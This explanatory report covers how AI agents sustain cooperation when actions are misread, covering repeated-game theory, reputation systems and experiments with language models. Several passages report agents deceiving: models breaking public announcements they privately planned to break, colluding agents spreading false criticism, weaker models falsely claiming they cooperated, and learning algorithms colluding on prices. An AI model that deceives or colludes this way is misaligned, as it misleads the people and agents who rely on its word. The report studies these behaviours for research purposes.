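Two agents on their own can reduce the loss by reporting less often, just as delaying test results does under public monitoring. Suppose each keeps its signals to itself for two weeks and then reports a failure only if both were bad. A careful agent gets a bad report 0.25% of the time, and an agent that is careless in one of the two weeks gets one 4.75% of the time. The penalty for each bad report has to rise from 2.2 points to 44, but careful agents lose an average of 0.11 points every two weeks instead of every week, so their average payoff rises from 2.89 to 2.94.

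If the agents report every T weeks and accuse each other only when all T signals were bad, the loss is 0.11/T points a week. Very patient agents can use a large T and get close to 3 points a week. But at δ = 0.9, a punishment can take away at most about 18 points, and even reporting every two weeks needs a δ of about 0.96.

The agents also must not communicate during the delay because, as with the running weekly score, an agent that knew it was already safe could stop working carefully. For the same reason, the delay fails if A's own signals reveal what B's agent saw.

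### Reports that check each other

Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna found another reason for agents to tell the truth. They studied firms that can secretly cut their prices and see only their own sales. If the firms' sales are more closely correlated when both keep to the agreed price than when one cheats, the firms can compare sales reports to detect cheating. *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information* (Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment in which the correlation between players' signals depends on their actions.

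Suppose each software company records every week whether the load on its system was high or low, and that high and low are equally likely whatever the agents do. The two companies' readings agree in 90% of weeks if both agents work carefully, but only half the time if either is careless. One company's reading alone contains no information about the other agent's work, but the agents can report their readings simultaneously and defect for a while if the reports differ.

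A careful agent that tells the truth causes a mismatch 10% of the time, and one that lies causes a mismatch 90% of the time. A careless agent causes a mismatch half the time whatever it reports, because it can't guess the other reading. The formula for joint punishment then applies with p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, so each mismatch has to take away 5 points and the agents average

3 − 0.1 × 2/0.4 = 2.5.

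This is less than 2.89, but each agent now strictly prefers to report truthfully. The agents have to report simultaneously, since one that heard the other's report first could repeat it.

### What people tell each other

Dvorak and Fehrler also ran a laboratory experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma under perfect, public or private monitoring. Some groups could exchange messages only before play, and others could do so repeatedly. Messages before play led to very high cooperation at the start, and under perfect monitoring they were enough to keep it high and stable. An earlier version of their paper reports that communication made players better off under all three kinds of monitoring.

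In the private treatment with repeated messages, Dvorak and Fehrler looked at what players wrote when they had always cooperated and had just received their first bad signal. Players reported the bad signal in their next message in 64% of cases and claimed a good one in only 1%. They often reported the bad signal by naming their payoff, since a payoff of 0 meant that they had cooperated and received a bad signal. About 8% of these messages also expressed trust, compared with 0.3% after a good signal.

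Threats were rare. Even before the first round, when about half of all messages proposed that both players cooperate, no more than 3% in any treatment hinted at punishment. Players were less open about their own defections, which fewer than 1% of messages revealed. The difference fits the theory, because reporting a bad signal gives the other player a chance to explain, while admitting a defection invites retaliation.

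These results may not carry over to AI agents. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) compares the same human data with games between people and an AI. Repeated communication substantially increased cooperation between people but had no detectable effect when one player was an AI.

### How one disagreement spreads through a group

So far, the agents have dealt with the same partner repeatedly. Agents that rarely meet the same partner twice can rely on indirect reciprocity, which means helping those who have helped others. In the standard model, two agents meet at random, and one (the donor) can give up a payoff of c so that the other (the recipient) gains b. Other agents see or hear about what the donor did and assign it good or bad standing according to a social norm.

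Researchers have identified eight norms, known as the "leading eight", that sustain almost full cooperation when errors are rare. Under all of them, agents in good standing help each other. An agent that refuses to help someone in good standing falls into bad standing, but can recover by helping someone in good standing. Refusing to help an agent in bad standing is justified and doesn't harm the refusing agent's standing. Stern Judging, the strict norm mentioned at the start, also puts an agent in bad standing for helping someone in bad standing.

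These norms work well as long as all agents share one list of who is in good standing. Suppose instead that four agents, A, B, C and D, each keep their own list and follow Stern Judging. All start in good standing. A helps B, but C misreads this as a refusal. Nobody makes another mistake.

| Encounter | C's conclusion | Everyone else's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A helps B, and C misreads it | A is bad | A is good |
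| C refuses to help A | C was justified | C is bad |
| B helps A | B is bad, for helping a bad agent | B is good |
| D refuses to help C | D is bad, for refusing a good agent | D was justified |

After four encounters and one mistake, C considers all the others bad and all of them consider C bad. This is the same deadlock as between two contrite agents, but it now includes agents that had no part in the original encounter. Under the milder norm of Simple Standing, B could help A and C would still consider B good, but the two refusals would still divide the group.

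Christian Hilbe and colleagues showed in 2018 that such disagreements can multiply and undermine the leading eight when agents form opinions privately and make errors in observing each other. Messages can prevent this if they make the agents' lists agree again. Whether the shared list is correct matters less, as the arbitration model for two agents also suggested.

### How much error a reputation system can tolerate

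When all agents agree on each other's reputations, *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* derives the exact effect of errors from the value of a good reputation. Under Stern Judging and Simple Standing, an agent in good standing receives b the next time it needs help, and one in bad standing receives nothing. After that, its standing depends only on what it does next. A good reputation is therefore worth exactly b, and an agent will help only if helping raises its chance of good standing by more than c/b.

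Suppose the group records the wrong standing 10% of the time (an assessment error), and 10% of defections pass for cooperation (a perception error). An agent that helps someone in good standing ends up in good standing 90% of the time. An agent that refuses ends up in good standing with probability

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

Helping therefore raises the chance of good standing by 72 percentage points. Cooperation is stable if 0.72b > c, so the benefit has to be at least 1.39 times the cost. Without errors, any benefit above the cost would be enough. In general, with an assessment error rate μ, a rate ε at which defections pass for cooperation, and an execution error rate μₑ, the condition is

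b/c > 1/[(1 − 2μ)(1 − μₑ)(1 − ε)].

Assessment errors do the most damage because they hurt agents that helped and protect agents that refused. Among the leading eight norms, Staying remains stable over the widest range of error rates. It leaves a donor's standing unchanged whenever the recipient is in bad standing, so the group draws no conclusions from these encounters, which are the most ambiguous.

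Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, show that cooperation is just as stable when the group observes only some of the donors' actions. If the group sees half of them, each action is half as likely to be judged, but each judgment affects an agent's standing for twice as long, so the two effects cancel. Cooperation is harder to sustain when agents sometimes can't look up a recipient's standing. If they can do so in only four encounters out of five, a good reputation is worth 0.8b, and b has to exceed 1.25c for cooperation to be stable, even without other errors.

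*The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2024) drops the assumption that everybody agrees. In its model, each observer may misread other agents' encounters, independently of other observers, but always sees its own encounters correctly. Agents judge each other only by whether they cooperated, regardless of the partner, so the chain of judgments in the table can't occur.

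Agents that rely on their own experience can sustain cooperation if the chance of meeting the same partner again, δ, exceeds c/b. For agents in a group of n that rely on what they see others do, the condition is

δ > c/[b + (n − 2)((1 − 2ε)b − c)].

For a group of 50 with b = 1.5c, the thresholds are:

| Error rate | Own experience | Observing others |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| 5% | 0.67 | 0.05 |
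| 10% | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 15% | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.67 | impossible |

Reputation lets agents cooperate even if they rarely meet again, but it fails abruptly at an error rate of about 17%. In Pal and colleagues' simulations of agents that imitate successful strategies, when partners met rarely, cooperation emerged only through indirect reciprocity. When they met often, direct experience led to more cooperation.

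### Gossip among language models

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can build a reputation system by talking. The agents played a donation game with no known end, and no pair met twice. Only the donor and the recipient saw what the donor did. In one version, the recipient then sent a public message about it in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. The researchers instructed every agent to maximize its own long-term payoff.

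| Model | Cooperation without gossip | Cooperation with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Gossip increased cooperation for all eight models, but the differences between models are uncertain because each figure averages only five runs and the standard error for Qwen is 24 percentage points. Much as the theory predicts, the reasoning models mostly defected when the game had a known last round, even with gossip, and cooperated less when future payoffs counted for less.

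In this game a recipient has little reason to lie, since it will never meet the donor again, so Zhu and colleagues also added two colluding agents that always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the colluders. The regular agents compared the public messages with their own experience, disregarded much of the false criticism and gradually stopped helping the colluders.

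In another version, donors could report their own behavior. Strong reasoning models mostly remained honest, while weaker ones sometimes defected but claimed to have cooperated, which lowered their own payoffs in the long run.

When Zhu and colleagues replaced the verbal messages with a bare 0 or 1 and did not explain which was good, cooperation fell sharply. Even with an explanation, several models did worse than with full messages. A verbal message can include a reason as well as a verdict, which may help agents agree on a norm.

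Recipients in these games always knew whether they had received help. The experiment therefore tests whether models can use and filter gossip, but not what happens when an honest witness misreads an action.

### Corrupted reports

In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) studied corrupted reports in a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best choice only if enough others cooperate. In the main setting, five copies of the same model chose one after another between "stag" and "hare". Stag gave a payoff of 4 if at least three agents chose it and 0 otherwise, while hare always gave 2. Each agent saw the earlier agents' choices and short explanations. For some agents, the software secretly reversed the choice and had the model write a new explanation to match.

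The table shows averages for seven models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5.

| | One agent in five reversed | Four agents in five reversed |
|---|---|---|
| At least three agents originally chose stag | 97.2% | 77.8% |
| At least three choices counted as stag | 97.2% | 12.3% |

Most of the collapse comes directly from the software reversing choices. If all five agents choose stag and the software reverses four of those choices, only one stag choice is left. The agents' own choices changed much less, although they did respond to what they saw. An agent was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag if all the earlier public choices had been stag than if none had.

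These results provide little evidence about false reports. The reversed choice both appeared in the public record and determined the payoffs, so the record correctly described what was carried out, and agents were right to believe it. This resembles an execution error, except that the agent did not intend the action and the others could not know that. As Liu and colleagues note, testing the effect of misleading messages alone would require a false record of choices that were carried out as made.

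### Announcements that agents plan to break

In a stag hunt, agents have little to gain from misleading each other. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers six games, including several in which an agent can gain from a false announcement. Groups of five agents played ten rounds. In each round, each agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then chose its action. Afterwards, all the agents saw every announcement, action and payoff.

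In groups of identical models, Claude Opus 4.6 broke between 0% and 62% of its announcements depending on the game, GPT-5.2 between 15% and 97%, and Llama 4 Maverick between 10% and 99%. Claude and GPT-5.2 were most honest in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so misleading the others gains little. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, the models' private plans had already described the deception more than 90% of the time. But the models wrote these plans on request, and the plans may not reflect how they reached their decisions.

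In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, each agent gains by ordering the expensive dish, but all earn 3 if everybody orders the cheap one and only 2 if nobody does. GPT-5.2 agents ordered a different dish from the one they had announced in 96.7% of cases. They kept announcing "cheap", ordered the expensive dish and earned 2. Llama agents broke their announcements slightly more often, in 98.4% of cases, but they announced "expensive", ordered the cheap dish and earned 2.99. A high rate of broken announcements therefore does not by itself mean that cooperation has failed.

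Honesty doesn't guarantee cooperation either. When Shi and colleagues put one Claude agent in a group with four GPT-5.2 agents, nearly all the agents lied in the first round. By the fourth round, they truthfully announced that they would order the expensive dish. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, but their payoffs stayed at 2.

A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned an average payoff of 0.02 a round, compared with 2.62 for the Claude agents. It tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would. When it announced last, after hearing everyone else, its average payoff fell to −0.10. The gap persisted for all ten rounds even though the Llama agent saw after each round that the others had lied, which suggests that exposing lies doesn't protect an agent that keeps believing the liars.

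The two software companies face the same problem when B's agent reports that A's code crashed. If B's company gets a discount for every crash, A's agent should ignore the report unless it can check it against something like a signed test log. The report is useful even without a log if B's company gains nothing from a crash, because any errors in it would then be honest mistakes.

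## How do today's AI agents behave when actions go wrong or are misread?

Researchers first studied this question with Q-learning, in which a program estimates through trial and error how much reward each action brings in each situation. In 2021, Emilio Calvano and colleagues put Q-learning algorithms into a market based on Green and Porter's cartel model, where sellers see a noisy market price but not what their rivals did. Nobody told the algorithms to collude, and they couldn't communicate. Given enough time to learn, they still kept prices high by threatening temporary price wars. Both weak demand and actual cheating set off these price wars, as in Green and Porter's equilibrium.

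Simple learning programs can therefore find such an arrangement on their own. But these programs learned a single market from scratch, over far more rounds than two companies' agents are likely to play.

A later paper, *Playing Against the Machine* (Kasberger et al., 2026), found that Q-learning algorithms in a repeated prisoner's dilemma rarely learn grim trigger. They sustain cooperation mostly through win-stay, lose-shift and a cycling strategy that people hardly ever use. Win-stay, lose-shift recovers from a single misreading in two rounds, so these algorithms may cope with misperception fairly well, though this is an inference from the rule, not a test result.

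The evidence on how language models behave in markets is mixed. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, cite some studies in which interacting agents pushed prices above the competitive level and others in which their choices looked almost random.

### Strategies that language models write

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which ChatGPT-4o then turned into Python programs. In earlier experiments, models chose one move at a time and often missed simple patterns, such as a partner copying their moves. A company can also inspect a written strategy before using it.

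Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompts. The default prompt described the game directly, the second had the model criticize and rewrite its first attempt, and the third presented the game as a real-world story, such as a trade negotiation. The cooperative and neutral strategies mostly resembled tit-for-tat.

The programs then played matches of 1,000 rounds with the payoffs used here. In the noisy matches, each move had a 10% chance of being replaced by its opposite. The table shows average payoffs per round.

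| Model and prompt | Cooperative against cooperative, no noise | With noise | Aggressive against cooperative, no noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, default | 3.00 | 2.62 | 2.09 | 2.17 |
| ChatGPT-4o, self-critique | 2.99 | 2.61 | 2.57 | 2.47 |
| ChatGPT-4o, story | 2.82 | 2.74 | 2.29 | 2.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | 2.99 | 2.07 | 1.42 | 1.45 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-critique | 2.86 | 2.05 | 2.18 | 2.02 |
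| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, story | 2.64 | 2.51 | 2.24 | 2.42 |

Some loss is unavoidable when 10% of moves flip, since even two agents that always try to cooperate average 2.89 points per round. Two agents playing generous tit-for-tat, which forgives one defection in three, average 2.74, and two playing plain tit-for-tat average 2.25. ChatGPT-4o's cooperative strategies thus came close to generous tit-for-tat. Claude's did worse than plain tit-for-tat under two of the three prompts.

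Willis and colleagues suggest that the story prompt made it easier for Claude to treat a defection as a possible accident. They also noticed that Claude's strategies often compared the two players' running totals. This may have made things worse, because one accidental defection is enough to put one player ahead.

### Which strategies take over

Willis and colleagues used a Moran process, a standard model of selection in a small population, to see what happens when successful agents spread. It starts with twelve agents, each labeled aggressive, cooperative or neutral. Every agent plays every other, drawing a random strategy with its label for each match. The model then picks one agent to copy, with probability proportional to its total payoff, and the copy replaces an agent picked at random. This repeats until all twelve agents have the same label.

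If the labels made no difference to payoffs, each type would take over in proportion to its starting share of the population. Aggressive agents would take over in 33% of runs that start with four agents of each type, and in 67% of runs that start with eight aggressive agents.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the default prompt and no noise, a cooperative agent in the balanced population initially averages 2.59 points per round and an aggressive one 1.64, so the cooperative agent is about 1.6 times as likely to be copied. Cooperative agents still score higher (2.19 to 1.32) even if eight of the twelve agents are aggressive, because aggressive agents get only 1 point per round against each other.

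The next table shows how often aggressive agents took over under the default prompt. The figures for the newer models come from 500 runs each, and those for the two older models come from 100 each.

| Model | Balanced start, no noise | With noise | Aggressive majority, no noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
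| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |

Noise made aggressive takeovers more common for all four newer models under all three prompts. With noise, takeover rates were 14% to 40% from a balanced start and 52% to 77% from an aggressive majority. Most of these rates were near or below the aggressive strategies' starting shares of 33% and 67%. Noise therefore mostly removed the advantage that cooperative strategies had without it, and gave aggressive strategies an advantage in only a few cases.

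Willis and colleagues explain the similar pattern in their results differently. They suggest that noise hides aggression, because agents hesitate to retaliate when they can't be sure a defection was deliberate. If so, aggressive strategies should earn more against cooperative ones when there is noise. This happened only under the story prompt, where aggressive strategies gained about 0.2 points. Under the other two prompts, aggressive strategies earned about as much as they did without noise, while cooperative strategies lost between 0.38 and 0.92 points against each other because they retaliated against accidental defections.

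### Have newer models become more robust?

Zúñiga Bolívar measures sensitivity to noise by how much less often the population ends up all cooperative with noise than without it. From a balanced start, the average drop is 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A difference this large could easily arise by chance (p ≈ 0.4), and the figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from a smaller study. Zúñiga Bolívar calls the evidence of improvement only suggestive. Of the two OpenAI models, the newer one had the larger drop, at 15 points for GPT-5.4 Mini compared with 6 for ChatGPT-4o.

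The measure also doesn't show how often aggressive agents take over. This matters more than whether neutral or cooperative agents do, because neutral strategies cooperate almost as much as cooperative ones. On average over the three prompts, noise raised the rate of aggressive takeovers by 17 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 12 for its predecessor. The newer model looks less robust by this count, although the difference is again too small to establish anything.

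The results also depend on a single set of 75 strategies for each model and prompt. Each company's own model turned its strategies into code, so some of the differences between companies may come from the models' programming ability. Zúñiga Bolívar cites a later study by Willis and colleagues with hundreds of agents, in which newer models produced worse outcomes for the group. It is unclear whether the larger population or the different way strategies spread explains the disagreement.

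### How models respond to a defection

A written strategy is fixed before play, whereas most agents decide as they go. Akata and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play repeated games move by move. *Playing Against the Machine* reports that GPT-4 tended not to forgive even a single defection and didn't adjust to the chance that the game would continue. By contrast, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which models from GPT-4's period forgave more and retaliated less than people do.

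*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) measured how often 25 models cooperated after their partner cooperated and after their partner defected. The games included several versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and most lasted ten rounds.

| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
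| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

As Affonso argues, a forgiveness rate of 4% to 9%, typical of Anthropic's models, is enough to keep one defection from locking both agents into permanent retaliation, but recovery would be slow. If two agents always reciprocated cooperation and forgave 4.5% of defections, one misreading would cause an average of 21 defections, compared with two if they forgave one in three. At Gemini 3 Flash's rate of 0.3%, it would cause more than 300. People forgive far more often. In Aoyagi and colleagues' New York experiment, where the temptation to defect was mild, players who saw each other's actual moves cooperated 41% of the time after a partner defected on them.

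These figures probably overstate how harsh the models would be toward a mostly cooperative partner. Some of the opponents were programs that always defect, and retaliation is the right response to them. The models also knew which round was the last, so they had little reason to repair cooperation near the end. The most advanced models played each game only once against each fixed opponent.

A result for one model also does not carry over to its successor. Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash.

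Even a single model's cooperation rate depends on how the experimenter presents the game. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, multiplied all the payoffs in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. This doesn't change the game, because the payoffs keep the same relative sizes. Yet all five models changed how often they cooperated, often in opposite directions, and the size of the effect depended on the prompt's language. When no payoff exceeded 1, all five cooperated more after being told "You are selfish" than after being told they were cooperative.

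### One betrayal, and a way back

Yao and colleagues injected a single betrayal into a game between two agents built on Google's Gemini Pro. Each agent chooses a quantity to produce and earns 15 minus the agents' total quantity for each unit it produces. If both maximize their own payoff, each produces 5 and earns 25. If both produce only 3.75, each earns 28.1. The agents started at 5 and reached 3.75 within five rounds. One agent reduced its quantity first, and the other followed.

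In round six, the researchers' software set one agent's output to 5.625, the most profitable response to the other agent's 3.75. The other agent retaliated by producing 5. The software then cut the first agent's output to 2.5, well below its share, and the other agent went back to 3.75.

This sequence resembles contrition, but the software made the conciliatory move, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would. An agent whose move was misread would have no apparent reason to make one. Yao and colleagues describe only one such sequence and don't report how often they repeated it. Their sample prompt for cooperative play also includes an instruction to punish exploitation, so the retaliation is not very surprising.

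A second result, which bears more directly on monitoring, is that groups of more than two agents came to cooperate when each agent could see what every other agent produced. When they saw only the total, they behaved erratically and did not reach the cooperative outcome. The total was exact and determined everyone's payoff, so in theory the agents could have cooperated until the total rose and then punished everyone. They reasoned that they couldn't estimate the others' payoffs without knowing how many others there were. Calvano's algorithms learned to use a much noisier signal of this kind, but only after long training.

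### Apologies and compensation

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, studied what models do after a defection when they can apologize. They told two copies of the same model what had supposedly happened in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma. Each copy decided whether to apologize, wrote a message of up to 30 words and chose a reason from a list, such as remorse or repairing trust. The copies then saw each other's decisions and made their next moves. In a second experiment, an apologizing agent could also compensate the other by taking over part of its penalty.

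Whether an apology led back to cooperation depended on the model. After one agent had defected alone, mutual cooperation followed apologies with compensation from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not those from Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral Large 3. Mistral Large 3 apologized after being exploited, then defected even when the other agent cooperated. An agent that receives an apology should therefore wait for the other agent's next move before relying on the apology, much as with the announcements that agents planned to break.

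Claude Opus 4.8 even apologized after both agents had cooperated. After a misreading, an apology from an agent that did nothing wrong could end the deadlock between two contrite agents, provided that the agent also accepts a round of retaliation. Such an apology seems pointless when both agents know what happened. The experiment didn't test apologies after a misreading, since both agents always received the same account of the last round. Each scenario also stood alone, so the agents had no real relationship to repair.

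### Language models as partners for people

In *Playing Against the Machine*, people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with GPT-5.2, and both sides saw every move correctly. Without chat, the human players cooperated in 49% of rounds. One chat before the first round raised this to 84%. Further chats between rounds made no detectable difference (less than one percentage point).

GPT-5.2 started by cooperating in at least nine games out of ten, and its play most resembled tit-for-tat. It rarely defected first, so a person almost always caused any breakdown in cooperation. But once someone had defected, GPT-5.2 punished for longer than people did. It is easy to cooperate with as long as it sees every move correctly. If it mistook cooperation for defection, it would punish an innocent player for a long time.

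### Which arrangements get models to cooperate

Tewolde and colleagues compared repeated play with several other ways to make cooperation worthwhile in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. They tested every combination of six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, and instructed each model to maximize its own points. In the main experiments, agents always received correct information about past actions.

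Under repetition, the same agents kept meeting, with an 80% chance of another round. Under reputation, partners changed every round, but each agent could see its partner's recent history. Under mediation, agents could let a third party choose their moves according to a published plan, such as cooperating for an agent only if the other agent had delegated too. Under contracts, agents could agree on payments that depended on each agent's actions. The agents wrote and voted on the mediation plans and contracts themselves.

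The table gives average payoffs on a scale from 0% (everyone defected) to 100% (everyone cooperated). The last column shows the result after a simulation in which higher-earning models gradually replaced the others.

| Arrangement | Average over all pairings | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' past partners included | 23% | not measured |
| Reputation, partner's own history only | 32% | not measured |
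| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

All of these arrangements can in theory sustain full cooperation, so the differences in results come from how the models used them. Reputation did worst, and adding information about a partner's earlier partners seems to have made it slightly worse, though the two figures are too uncertain to rank. In theory this information should help, because it lets an agent distinguish a justified refusal to cooperate from a selfish one. Under reputation, the models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in its last round. A group that punishes this readily would probably also punish many agents for punishing others.

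Misread actions would directly affect repetition and reputation, which depend on what agents believe about past moves. Mediation is less vulnerable because the mediator makes the moves itself and only needs to know which agents have delegated to it. Contracts need someone to establish what each agent did, but they can tolerate mistakes in that record surprisingly well.

Suppose the two software companies agree that an agent whose delivery fails a test must pay the other 2.25 points, and that each test result is wrong 5% of the time. Careless work gains an agent 2 points but raises its chance of having to pay from 5% to 95%, which raises its average payment by 2.03 points. A careless agent is therefore slightly worse off, even if the agents never meet again. When both agents are careful, each sometimes pays by mistake but receives mistaken payments just as often, so each still averages 3 points.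 Unlike joint punishment, the payments don't reduce the pair's total.

The companies would need a test that neither can influence and a way to enforce the payment, both of which Tewolde and colleagues provided for their agents.

### Execution errors in place of misperception

In almost all of these experiments with language models, either nothing goes wrong or the wrong move actually happens and both agents see it. The flipped moves in the two tournaments counted toward the score, and the betrayal in Yao and colleagues' game reduced the other agent's payoff. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) comes closer to the crashed code, since its agents must infer a teammate's mistakes from indirect evidence and can pay to check. But there, too, the teammate's answer is actually wrong when the evidence points to a failure.

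For simple rules, the type of error makes little difference to the payoffs. At a 10% error rate, two agents that forgive one defection in three average 2.74 with execution errors and 2.84 with perception errors. The payoff is slightly higher with perception errors because a cooperative move still benefits an agent that misreads it. Results from tournaments with flipped moves should therefore apply reasonably well to misread moves when strategies respond only to the other agent's last move.

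They carry over less well to agents that apologize, track who is at fault or infer what the other agent is thinking. Contrite tit-for-tat coped much worse with misperception than with execution errors, and so did Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' Bayesian agents. Language models that can talk and reason about intentions may have similar trouble. An agent accused of something it didn't do may respond quite differently from one that knows it made a mistake.

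The tournaments would need only a small change to test this. The software would change the entry that one of the two agents sees in its history, but not the actual move or the score. The strategies that the models have already written could play such matches without modification.

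## When is it worth paying to check another agent's actions?

Agents that pay for every check want to make only as many as they need to deter careless work. That number depends on how patient they are, how good their free signals are, and whether anyone has a reason to check. We assume for now that a check never errs. For example, the companies' agents might exchange work logs that show beyond doubt whether each worked carefully that week.

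### Checking at random

Suppose the agents learn about each other's work only through checks. After each week's deliveries, a shared random draw triggers a check with probability m, in which each agent examines the other's work and both see the results. If the check shows that either agent was careless, both defect forever.

Working carelessly for one week gains an agent T − R = 2 points. With probability m a check exposes it, and it then gets P = 1 instead of R = 3 in every later week. Careful work pays if

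(1 − δ)(T − R) ≤ δm(R − P).

With the payoffs used here, T − R and R − P are both 2, so the condition becomes

δ ≥ 1/(1 + m).

If the agents check every week, the threshold is 1/2, as under perfect monitoring. At δ = 0.9, m only has to be 1/9, so one check in nine weeks is enough. The agents can use such a harsh punishment because a careful agent never fails a perfect check. With an unreliable test, they had to keep the punishment as mild as possible.

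Agents have to check slightly more often when each check deducts more points, because they then gain less from cooperation and lose less when it ends. If each check deducts 1 point, the agents have to check every eight or nine weeks, and they average 2.88 points. If it deducts more than 4.5 points, no rate of random checking sustains cooperation at δ = 0.9.

The calculation assumes that checks are never wrong, that both agents see the result and that they carry out every check the draw calls for. It also assumes that A's agent can't tell in advance when a check is coming. If it could, it would work carelessly in the eight weeks out of nine without one. Execution errors would also be a problem, because a check would reveal carelessness that the agent never intended, and permanent defection is a bad response to that.

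Agents that interact more often don't need more frequent checks. If the companies' agents exchange work every hour and are as patient per week as slower agents, examining one randomly chosen hour of work every nine or ten weeks is enough, because a perfect check is conclusive about the period it covers, however short. Agents that punished each other based on gradually accumulating evidence could not cooperate at all at that speed.

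Checking is harder with more agents. If one auditor can examine only one agent per round, each of a thousand agents faces a check with probability 0.001, and the same condition requires δ to be at least 0.999. Sugaya and Wolitzky, in an earlier version of their work on large groups, show that random auditing is still close to the best a large group can do. It supports a folk theorem if the information available per agent is large enough relative to the discount rate. The information required exceeds the theoretical minimum by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of agents, and that logarithm is about 7 for a thousand agents.

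### Checking after an alarm

Agents that have a free signal can check only when the signal looks bad. In the joint-test example, where careful work fails with probability p = 0.1 and careless work with probability q = 0.9, the agents averaged 2.75 points because the punishment for each failed test had to lower their payoff by (T − R)/(q − p) = 2.5 points.

Now suppose that they examine each other's work after every failed test and punish only proven carelessness. Careful agents are then never punished. They check one week in ten, so if each check lowers each agent's score by k points, they average 3 − 0.1k. This beats 2.75 if k is below 2.5. A perfect check is therefore worth up to (T − R)/(q − p) points to each agent, which equals the punishment it replaces.

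This value assumes that the check is never wrong, that both agents see its result and that they always carry out the check when an alarm occurs. Patient agents don't have to check after every alarm. At δ = 0.9, they can ignore most alarms and check after about one in eight, chosen at random. A careless agent is still exposed with a probability of about 1/9, but careful agents are checked only about once in 80 weeks. The alarm reduces the number of checks by a factor of q/p, here 9, by directing them to the weeks in which careless work is most likely.

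The table compares the arrangements at δ = 0.9 if each check costs each agent 1 point.

| Arrangement | Average time between checks | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Punish after every failed test, no checks | – | 2.75 |
| Check at random, ignore the tests | 8.5 weeks | 2.88 |
| Check after every failed test | 10 weeks | 2.90 |
| Check after about one failed test in eight | 80 weeks | 2.99 |

Even at 10 points a check, agents that use the last arrangement would average about 2.9. So even checks that take many points can be worthwhile for patient agents that have a reasonable alarm and randomly choose which alarms to follow up.

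### Why would anyone check?

So far the agents have carried out their checks whether or not doing so was in their interest. But B's agent wastes its money by checking work that is certain to be careful, and if nobody checks, an agent gains by working carelessly. Game theorists study this conflict in inspection games.

In this example, A's agent makes a single delivery, and B's agent can spend half a point to examine it. If B's agent finds careless work, A's company has to pay B's company 4 points. B's agent works carefully in any case. A's payoff is listed first.

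| | B checks | B doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| **A works carefully** | 3, 2.5 | 3, 3 |
| **A works carelessly** | 1, 3.5 | 5, 0 |

In every cell, one of the two agents would gain by switching, so in the only equilibrium both choose at random. B's agent checks half the time, so careless work earns A's agent an average of (1 + 5)/2 = 3, the same as careful work. A's agent works carelessly one time in eight, so the average benefit of a check equals the half point B's agent gives up to make it. Some careless work has to remain, because otherwise B's agent would stop checking.

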